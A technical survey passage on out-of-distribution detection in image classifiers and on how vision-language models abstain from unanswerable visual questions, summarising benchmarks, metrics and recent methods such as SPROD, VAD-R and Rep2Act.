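The systems accepted far more of the birdless scenes than of the unrelated images. A stronger correlation between bird and background made both kinds harder to reject, though the size of this effect for birdless scenes is uncertain because results varied by about 12 points between runs.

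Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the systems accepted about 60% of the birdless scenes even when the background was useless for telling the birds apart (first column). They probably did so because every training image contained an object, as with training on random backgrounds. The correlation does help to explain why the networks called 93.9% of the birdless water scenes "waterbird".

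Changing the score helped much more with unrelated images than with birdless scenes. With a 70% match, Ming and colleagues found the following FPR95 values. The Gram score, like the Mahalanobis distance, uses the network's features:

| Score | Birdless scenes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| Energy | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4% | 0.8% |
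| Gram | 58.3% | 0.7% |

The Mahalanobis distance was only 5 points better than softmax confidence on scenes without birds. Someone who tested it only on unrelated images would have concluded that it had almost solved the problem.

The same thing happened in a task without landscapes. Ming and colleagues trained a network to tell grey hair from other hair on photographs in which most grey-haired people were men. With the energy score, the system accepted 71.3% of photographs of bald men, who have no hair to classify, but only 13.9% of unrelated images.

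### Why training doesn't remove the background cue

Ming and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a network trained on photographs from many places can still fail to ignore backgrounds, even though backgrounds differ from place to place. In their model, an image consists of bird features and background features. Both vary randomly around averages that depend on the class, and the background averages also depend on the place.

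They prove that if there are no more places than background features, and the background averages are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the background features, b, is equally informative in every place. Using b as well as the bird features lowers the error rate in every place, so training on more places of this kind does not push the network to discard b.

Now take an image with no information about the bird. If the two classes are equally common, the classifier's output is

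P(waterbird) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βb))

where β measures how informative b is. The output depends only on the background, and a large enough b makes it as close to 1 as one likes. For example, suppose that β is 1 and that b varies around an average of 1 for waterbird backgrounds, with a standard deviation of 1. A confidence of 99% requires b to be about 2.3, which is true of roughly a tenth of those backgrounds. Nearly half would give a confidence above 90%.

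These percentages come from the chosen values. The proof shows only that such images exist, and it applies only to the classifier's confidence. A distance-based score could still detect the empty scene, because the scene's bird features lie between those of the two classes. In the hair-colour task, the features of bald men did lie between the two classes, but some overlapped with those of people with hair.

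### SPROD

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a distance score for this problem, called SPROD. It needs the training images and their class labels, but no OOD images and no record of which background each image has. It has three steps:

1. Run every training image through a pretrained network, rescale its features to length 1, and average them within each class. The average is the class's prototype.
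2. Label each training image with the class of the nearest prototype. Divide each class into the images that got the right label and those that got each wrong label, then average each group separately. Waterbirds that come out as "landbird", for instance, are probably the ones on land.
3. Move each image to whichever of its own class's group averages is nearest, then recompute the averages.

The rejection score is the distance from a new image to the nearest of the final prototypes.

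An example with invented numbers shows why the split helps. It assumes the network has only two features and leaves out the rescaling. The first feature is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird. The second is 1.5 for water and −1.5 for land. If 90% of the birds are on their usual background, the first step puts the waterbird prototype at (1, 1.2) and the landbird prototype at (−1, −1.2). A waterbird on land, at (1, −1.5), is 2.7 from the waterbird prototype but only 2.0 from the landbird prototype, so it is wrongly labelled a landbird.

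One bird in ten is on the unusual background, so accepting 95% of the birds requires a threshold of at least 2.0. An empty lake, at (0, 1.5), is 1.0 from the waterbird prototype, so the system accepts it. The second step adds separate prototypes for waterbirds on land, at (1, −1.5), and for landbirds on water. Every bird now lies exactly on a prototype, so the threshold can be close to 0. The empty lake is still 1.0 from the nearest prototype, so the system now rejects it.

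The third step changes nothing in this example. With real photographs, the first prototypes label some waterbirds on land correctly, and the third step moves those birds into the right group.

On Waterbirds with a 90% match, SPROD accepted 4.7% of the birdless scenes, compared with 49.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 87.9% for softmax confidence. But the nearest-neighbour distance accepted 4.8%, so the three steps can't explain most of the improvement since 2021. The network's training probably matters more. Ming and colleagues had trained their networks on Waterbirds, while Zohrabi and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 without further training. When Zohrabi and colleagues did train the network further on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for scores that use features. A network that only has to separate two kinds of bird may lose features that would show whether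 there is a bird.

The steps had a clearer benefit on UrbanCars, a collection in which car type correlates with both the background and a nearby object. SPROD accepted 19.0% of the images without a car, compared with 42.5% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Neither method worked on images of bald men. SPROD accepted 93.7% of them, the best result of the twelve methods tested, but accepted none of the unrelated images in the same task.

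SPROD also depends on some exceptions in the training set. If every waterbird is on water, the second step has no misclassified waterbirds to group.

### Spurious ImageNet

Waterbirds is artificial and has two classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which defined a harmful cue as one that triggers a class by itself, introduced Spurious ImageNet, a larger test with real photographs. The researchers first looked for subgroups within the training images of each ImageNet class. They calculated how much each feature added to the class's logit for every image, then used principal component analysis to find the main ways these contributions varied. One component for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which appeared in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

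A person then inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 harmful cues in 233 classes remained. The researchers chose 100 cues, each for a different class, and searched a collection of nine million photographs for images in which the corresponding component was strong. They kept 75 photographs for each cue. For each photograph, two people had to agree that it showed the cue but not the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the missing class. The photographs can't show how often classifiers make this mistake in ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for causing it.

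For the hummingbird class, the AUROC measures how well a network's probability for "hummingbird" separates ordinary hummingbird photographs from the feeder photographs. The network's score is the average AUROC over the 100 classes, and a network that ignored the cues would score close to 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 after training on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when it had first trained on ImageNet-21k. A version trained only on ImageNet-21k, which has a much longer list of classes, scored 0.943. That list includes bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so the network has a correct label for some of the photographs. This supports the view that ImageNet's shorter list causes part of the problem.

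The researchers also tried subtracting what the feeder component adds to the hummingbird logit, and did the same for the other cues. For the network they had used to find the cues, this raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. For EVA-G, one of the strongest networks tested, the score rose only from 0.919 to 0.925.

Zohrabi and colleagues used Spurious ImageNet in a different way, to test whether a single rejection score could separate all of its photographs from ordinary images of the 100 classes. Their AUROC values are therefore not comparable with those above. In the table, GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients, ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the energy, and SHE compares an image's features with stored patterns from the training images:

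| Method | AUROC, Spurious ImageNet | FPR95, Spurious ImageNet | FPR95, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD | 0.853 | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| GradNorm | 0.852 | 54.7% | 4.8% |
| ReAct | 0.836 | 57.5% | 4.3% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.831 | 74.1% | 34.8% |
| SHE | 0.830 | 52.6% | 7.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.774 | 70.4% | 0.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.584 | 90.5% | 11.9% |

Three other methods had a lower FPR95 than SPROD here, although Zohrabi and colleagues describe SPROD as superior in all their experiments. They explain that the collection suits SPROD less well because most of the collection's cues go with only one class. SPROD uses mistakes to find its groups, and a hummingbird at a feeder is unlikely to be mistaken for something else. Even the best method accepted more than half of the photographs. *SpurLens* (2025) has since used the same 100 classes to test models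 that answer in words.

### ImageNet-O and contaminated test sets

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced ImageNet-O in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It tests classifiers on unknown objects rather than on scenes without the object. To build it, they took photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, removed the 1,000 standard classes, and kept images that a ResNet-50 gave a standard label with high confidence. They then picked 2,000 clear photographs by hand.

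They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 16.7%, the share of OOD images in the test. The ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, unsurprisingly, since the images were chosen to fool a network of that type. But other networks also scored low, with 18.0% for a larger ResNet and 24.8% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer.

Many ImageNet-O images are not OOD. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein examined 400 random images from each of several popular test sets. They found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images, 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, and 59.5% of those from Places, a collection of scenes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark.

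Such errors penalise good networks. One photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as wrongly accepting an OOD image. A weaker network labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, FPR95 fell, in some cases by more than half.

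Contamination also raises the FPR95 that an ideal system would get. If 59.5% of the Places images contain a known class, and a system accepts 95% of those and none of the others, its measured FPR95 is about 57%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 30% on Places for a method that uses CLIP. If the paper used the same selection of images, the method must have rejected at least about half of those with a known class, so its low FPR95 partly reflects excessive rejection.

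Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images for ImageNet objects. OpenOOD, a widely used set of tests, uses NINCO and the contaminated SSB-hard as its near-OOD images, according to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). The more recent collection of ImageNet's own labelling mistakes is even harder. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that no combination of model and score had an FPR95 below 51% on it.

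Anyone who collects empty scenes needs to check them for known classes. A lake photograph may include a distant duck, and the shore itself is a known class for an ImageNet classifier.

### From FPR95 to the share of false labels

The share of accepted labels that name something absent is one minus the precision, so it depends on how common OOD images are as well as on FPR95. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images and accepts 95% of those with birds and 74.2% of the empty scenes, the rates for the energy score on Waterbirds with a 70% match.

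If half of the images are empty, the system accepts 4,750 of the 5,000 bird images and 3,710 of the 5,000 empty scenes. About 44% of the accepted labels then name a bird that is absent. If only a tenth are empty, it accepts 8,550 bird images and 742 empty scenes, and the share falls to 8%. The table adds two other cases, including the mix from the Kenyan camera traps, where 81% of the images had no animal. The last column uses SPROD's lower FPR95:

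| Empty scenes among all images | False labels at 74.2% FPR95 | False labels at 4.7% FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 43.9% | 4.7% |
| 81% | 76.9% | 17.4% |

These figures leave out bird images that the classifier accepts but labels with the wrong kind of bird. With the Kenyan mix, keeping false labels to 5% at the same coverage would require an FPR95 of about 1.2%. A system with an excellent benchmark score can therefore still produce many false labels if most of the images are empty.

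### When measures disagree about the best system

On Spurious ImageNet, SPROD had the highest AUROC but only the fourth-lowest FPR95, while SHE had the lowest FPR95 and the fifth-highest AUROC. The rankings can differ because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and FPR95 uses only one. FPR95 is more relevant for a system that will run at 95% coverage.

Neither measure reflects whether the classifier labels the accepted in-distribution images correctly. Researchers sometimes use OSCR for that. Franc and colleagues define it as the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the accepted in-distribution images against the share of OOD images accepted. OSCR does not account for coverage, so a system can score well while rejecting many images it should accept.

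The artificial data that Franc and colleagues used to illustrate their combined rule shows the conflict. Each image was a single number, and the three known classes were bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3. The OOD images formed a narrow bell curve, also centred on 3. The limits in the last column are the same as before, at least 70% coverage and at most 20% of OOD images accepted:

| Rejection score | AUROC | OSCR | Selective risk within the limits |
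|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio alone | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| Chance of error plus 0.2 times the density ratio | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| Chance of error alone | 0.76 | 0.86 | can't meet the limits |

AUROC and OSCR rank the three scores in opposite orders, so both place the same score second, although it has the lowest selective risk within the limits. The orders are reversed because the OOD images lie at the centre of the third class, where the classifier is rarely wrong. Thresholding the density ratio rejects images there and keeps more from the first two classes, which overlap and cause many errors. Thresholding the chance of error rejects more images from the first two classes and keeps those at the centre of the third, including most of the OOD images.

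The same reversal appeared with real images. Franc and colleagues tested six scores on a classifier of handwritten digits, with letters as the OOD images. ViM, which combines features and logits, had the highest AUROC (0.983) but the lowest OSCR (0.990). Softmax confidence had the lowest AUROC (0.936) but the highest OSCR (0.996). At 80% coverage, selective risk was 0.014% with softmax confidence and 0.193% with ViM. That difference would matter little to someone mainly concerned about letters being read as digits.

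Franc and colleagues recommend reporting selective risk together with coverage and the share of OOD images accepted. For a classifier that relies on backgrounds, that share is informative only if reported separately for each type of OOD image. Using the Mahalanobis distance, Ming and colleagues' system accepted 69% of birdless scenes and 0.8% of unrelated images. Pooling equal numbers of both would give a rate of about 35%, which is far from either.

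The report should also state the assumed share of OOD images. If a tenth of the images are OOD and all of those are birdless scenes, about 7.5% of that system's accepted labels would name a bird that isn't there. If the OOD images are all unrelated images, the figure would be about 0.1%. A biologist whose cameras mostly photograph empty water can use the coverage and the separate acceptance rates to redo the calculation for that mix.

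## Giving vision-language models the option to abstain

A vision-language model takes text as well as images, so a user can change its list of labels without retraining it. Whether the model can decline to choose from the list depends on how it produces its answer. Some models score how well captions fit an image, and others write their answer.

### Matching captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image into a list of numbers and each caption into another list of the same length. It measures the similarity of the two lists by the cosine of the angle between them. To use CLIP as a classifier, engineers write one caption per class, such as "a photo of a cow", and choose the class whose caption is most similar to the image. To get probabilities, they multiply the similarities by a constant of about 100 and apply softmax.

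The choice is still forced, because one of the captions always fits best. Here are some invented similarities for the empty pasture:

| Caption | Similarity | Probability with three captions | Probability with four captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cow | 0.24 | 0.880 | 0.007 |
| a photo of a horse | 0.22 | 0.119 | 0.001 |
| a photo of a boat | 0.17 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| a photo of an empty pasture | 0.29 | not offered | 0.992 |

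With three captions, CLIP renormalises over the known classes, as a standard classifier does. The fourth caption solves this problem for empty pastures without any training, but only because someone expected such images, and it would not help with a photograph of a keyboard. A caption such as "none of these" is also unlikely to help much, because it doesn't describe anything visible for an image to match.

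Engineers can also reject an image if its best similarity is too low. Unlike the probabilities, the similarity between the pasture image and "a photo of a cow" stays at 0.24 whatever other captions they offer. But this is only another rejection score, and a threshold on it can still reject images it should accept and accept images it should reject.

### Answering in words

Other vision-language models generate their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Such a model can always output "There is no animal in this picture", so its design doesn't force it to name a cow.

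A prompt can bring back the forced choice by listing four options and asking for a letter, and so can the scoring method. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, took the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not answer outside the list.

Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, tested how much a list of options matters. They collected 300 images of surreal scenes, animals fused with objects, and fictional or mythological figures, and wrote five questions for each that they considered unanswerable. One prompt gave four answers, all of them wrong, and the other gave none. Both prompts told the model to return the number 5 if its answer was something like "It is impossible to answer", so neither was strictly a forced choice. The table shows how often each model abstained:

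| Model | Fictional figures, with options | Fictional figures, without | Surreal scenes, with options | Surreal scenes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 57.1% | 89.2% | 48.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 14.4% | 79.2% | 25.8% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 15.2% | 61.0% | 29.2% | 46.6% |
| LLaVA 7B (2023) | 0.0% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 98.0% |

All four models abstained more often without the options. But without them, LLaVA also abstained on about 97% of 1,000 ordinary questions that had answers, so its increase doesn't show that it distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on about 15% of those ordinary questions.

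The exact rates are less certain than the effect of the options. One question is about how Zeus generates electricity, which someone could reasonably answer from mythology. Some responses were counted as answers even though they came with justifications such as "The premise of the question is nonsensical", which a reader would probably take as declining to answer.

### "None of the above"

In October 2026, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, reported a test closer to image classification. Their models had to pick the description that fitted a photograph of a bird or dog, from options describing different species or breeds. In one version of the test, they removed the correct description and added "None of the above", which was then the only right answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of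 the time. Two open models from 2024 and 2025 took this version:

| Options | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, dogs | InternVL2.5-8B, birds | InternVL2.5-8B, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions without class names | 3.2% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 33.5% |
| Descriptions with class names | 20.0% | 11.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% |

Adding the names of the species or breeds helped Qwen considerably but made little difference to InternVL. Both models chose "None of the above" every time when the wrong options came from unrelated domains, so they were able to use that option. They failed when a wrong description nearly fitted the animal, much as image classifiers are worst at rejecting close relatives of their known classes.

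The models may have avoided "None of the above" partly because it is short. Atabuzzaman and colleagues mainly studied the models' preference for long options, which was strong. Qwen chose the right bird description 64.9% of the time when all four were long, but only 26.6% when the right one was short and the others long. If length were the main reason for avoiding "None of the above", shortening the wrong descriptions should have helped a lot. Without class names, it raised Qwen's score only from 3.2% to 5.8% on birds and from 3.8% to 9.2% on dogs. However, even the short descriptions were longer than "None of the above".

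They also blurred the photographs, this time keeping the correct description and adding "None of the above" as a fifth option. InternVL chose the new option for 85% to 97% of the blurred images and Qwen for 5% to 10%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues call InternVL's behaviour appropriate, but its answer was literally false because one description fit the animal. A model that can't make out the animal needs an option such as "I can't tell".

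### How to word the option

Fauzan and Surya offered that kind of option in a study from October 2026. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, drew a red box around one object in each and asked what it was. The models had four object names to choose from, plus an option to abstain. In one prompt this option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", and in another it was "I don't know". The table shows the results for fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres. The accuracy column comes from a separate run with no option to abstain, where guessing would give 25%:

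| Model | Accuracy | Chose "I cannot tell…" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 85% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 95% | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 97% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 92% | 91% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | 100% | 99% |

The wording mattered most for Qwen3-VL-2B and hardly at all for Gemma. SmolVLM2's 100% is misleading because the model also chose "I cannot tell…" for 96% of the clear photographs. When it had no option to abstain, it identified 85% of the objects in those photographs.

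The models abstained much less often when they were asked whether the boxed object was, for example, a horse, and could answer "Yes", "No" or abstain. At 7.8 metres, four of the five models chose "I cannot tell…" for at most 10% of these questions. In the thickest fog they answered "No" almost every time, which was wrong whenever the box contained the named object. A model's abstention rate on one form of question therefore does not reliably predict its rate on another.

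Asking for a confidence rating didn't solve the problem either. In the thickest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B did no better than guessing but gave an average confidence of 90%. When instructed to give a low number if the image was too unclear, it gave an average of 96%. All five models are small, with two to five billion parameters, and larger ones may follow such instructions better.

### Making sure the image doesn't contain the answer

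To test whether a model invents an answer, researchers need to know that the image doesn't contain one. They can edit the image to remove the answer, but edits can reveal which questions are unanswerable, just as a silhouette can reveal the missing object in a background-only image.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, measured this problem in existing tests by training small classifiers to predict whether a question was answerable when given only the image or only the text. TUBench makes some questions unanswerable by blanking out cells in a table, and for one group of its questions, the classifier given only the image was right more than 99% of the time. In another test, MM-UPD, the classifier given only the text was about 90% accurate.

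He and Chen built a new test, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. A language model wrote the questions, and they discarded those whose answerability was easy to predict from the wording. A second model compared each remaining unanswerable question with its photograph and kept 926 out of 4,066. A person then checked 100 test questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and found 93 correctly annotated. Only 9.5% of the unanswerable questions concern something absent from the scene. Most concern details that are too small to see or hidden behind something, so the results are only indirect evidence about empty pastures.

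*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of tests made with a physics simulator. Many pairs consist of two videos, one showing how an event ends and the other hiding the ending behind a wall or stopping before it. In the remaining pairs, the video stays the same but the question changes, for instance to ask about a ball of a colour that isn't in the video. Controlling the simulation lets the researchers hide an outcome without retouching a photograph.

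Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 answers that each of six models gave to unanswerable questions, and found that 87% to 99% of them described things the video didn't show. This resembles Azure's reports of sheep on empty hillsides, but the test didn't vary the background, so it can't show that background cues were responsible. The models were about four times as likely to abstain when the question was faulty as when the video lacked the evidence.

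### How often newer models abstain

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models in 2026 with several prompts. One prompt didn't mention abstaining, and another told the model to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often five of the models abstained:

| Model | Unanswerable, ordinary prompt | Answerable, ordinary prompt | Unanswerable, "I don't know" prompt | Answerable, "I don't know" prompt |
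|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 1.5% | 83% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 1.5% | 78% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 0.7% | 64% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 2.8% | 76% | 25.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% | 9.6% | 46% | 12.7% |

One instruction greatly improved results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro with few needless abstentions, but it made Gemma, a much smaller model, abstain on a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

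To combine these rates with accuracy, Pramono and colleagues use the score

accuracy × max(0, abstention on unanswerable questions − abstention on answerable questions)

A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. The best score was 0.292 with the ordinary prompt and 0.568 with permission to abstain.

Reasoning before answering had mixed effects on abstention. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of unanswerable questions when it reasoned first and 34% when it did not. The reasoning version of a large Qwen3-VL model abstained on 29%, compared with 38% for the version without reasoning. In about a quarter of the Qwen3-VL reasoning texts that Pramono and colleagues examined, the model expressed doubt but then gave an unsupported answer.

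He and Chen compared two ways of asking about the same photographs. In one, the model received only the question. In the other, it had to say whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image:

| Model | Abstained when asked the question | Recognised unanswerable questions when asked to judge | Recognised answerable questions when asked to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
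| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |

The percentages rise sharply from the first column to the second, but the last column is needed to interpret the rise. Claude Haiku 4.5 also called most of the answerable questions unanswerable, so its 98.7% largely reflects a general tendency to answer no. GPT-5.4 mini distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well when asked to judge them, but rarely abstained when given only the question.

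The three closed models in the table are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. Pramono and colleagues tested more capable models, but developers had released stronger ones by December 2026, so the results may understate how well the best current models abstain.

### What the models' internal signals show

The gap between judging and answering could arise because the model only works out whether a question is answerable when someone asks it to. He and Chen tested this by looking at the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token, just before the model began its reply. For a given layer, they averaged the hidden states for answerable and unanswerable training questions and drew a line between the two averages. They then scored each new question by its position along that line:

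z = (h − c) · d / σ

Here h is the hidden state, c is the midpoint between the averages, d is the unit vector from the unanswerable average to the answerable one, and σ is the typical spread. A negative score means the hidden state lies on the unanswerable side.

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the direction taken from prompts that asked for a judgement also worked on hidden states from prompts that contained only the question, where its score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. So information about whether a question was answerable was present before the model started to answer, even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement. Yet the model abstained on only 13.3% of the unanswerable test questions when it received the questions alone.

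That doesn't prove that the model uses the information, since the researchers supplied labelled examples to find the direction. Pramono and colleagues found similar signals in three open models and tested them by changing the models' hidden states. They calculated the average difference between the hidden states for unanswerable and answerable cases in one dataset, then added or subtracted it at a single layer while the model wrote its answers to questions from another dataset.

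When Qwen3-VL-8B was given permission to say "I don't know", adding the difference raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. The signal can therefore influence whether the model declines. With the ordinary prompt, however, adding the difference raised abstention on answerable videos only from 0% to 1%. In LLaVA-Video-7B, adding it raised abstention to about 50% with either prompt, so not every model needs permission as Qwen does.

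He and Chen suggest that training causes the gap by rewarding helpful answers whether or not the image supports them. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the rewards. The large effect of a single instruction does fit the idea that ordinary prompts favour answering.

### Remedies and needless abstention

Instructing a model to abstain is the easiest remedy, but it can sharply reduce a weak model's accuracy on answerable questions. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6 7B on UNK-VQA, a set of ordinary and altered visual questions with "Unanswerable" as one of the options. Telling the model to refuse when the evidence was insufficient raised its accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 93.8% but cut its accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 6.1%.

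Hasanov and colleagues' own method, also called Dr. No, changes the model's internal signals instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They looked for features that were active when the model correctly abstained, and for others that were active when it correctly answered. While the model reads the prompt, Dr. No strengthens the features linked to abstaining and weakens those linked to answering. It makes a larger change if the abstention features are already active, which is meant to limit the effect on answerable questions.

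On UNK-VQA, this raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% and lowered it on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. That is a better balance than the instruction achieved, but a simpler version that changed the hidden states without the autoencoder did nearly as well, with 45.2% on unanswerable questions and 33.1% on answerable ones.

Results on MM-UPD depended on why the question was unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues counted a pair of questions as correct only if the model answered the normal one and abstained on the unanswerable one. Dr. No raised the share of correct pairs from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't suit the image, which is the case closest to asking about an absent animal. When only the correct option was missing, Dr. No raised the share from 24.6% to 30.2%, while rejecting low-probability answers reached 41.3%. The question still suits the image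 in that case, so Dr. No has little mismatch to detect.

He and Chen retrained the model to make the decision explicit. Their method, Rep2Act, makes it produce the token A (answerable) or U (unanswerable) before its explanation and answer. The choice between A and U combines two estimates:

P(A) = α · P_H(A) + (1 − α) · P_V(A)

P_H comes from a small classifier that takes the hidden states as input, P_V comes from the model's own scores for the two tokens, and α sets the weight of each. One part of the training loss penalises the model unless the correct token's score is at least 1 higher than the other's. For example, if an unanswerable question gives A a score of 2.0 and U a score of 1.6, the penalty is 1.4. Another part trains the model to write an explanation that agrees with the token.

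With Rep2Act, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer on 86.3% of VAD-R questions, up from 56.7%. Much of the gain came from the training examples, because ordinary training to produce the token and a reference response reached 76.7%. The gains were small on tests built in other ways, with scores rising from 53.3% to 56.8% on TUBench and from 50.6% to 55.4% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen also tried CLIP-UP, which feeds CLIP's comparison of the image and question into the model to help it decide whether to abstain. It reached 55.4% on TUBench and 51.2% on UNK-VQA.

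He and Chen conclude that Rep2Act doesn't cause excessive refusal, partly because accuracy on three standard tests fell by less than one point. On VAD-R, however, the original 3B model attempted every answerable question, while the retrained one attempted 86.7%, refusing about one in eight. Some of the refused questions might have received wrong answers anyway.

Half of the questions in VAD-R are unanswerable, which makes this trade look better than it would in many uses. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, Rep2Act would prevent about 73 unsupported answers and add 120 needless refusals. That would be worthwhile only if an unsupported answer were at least 1.6 times as harmful as a needless refusal.
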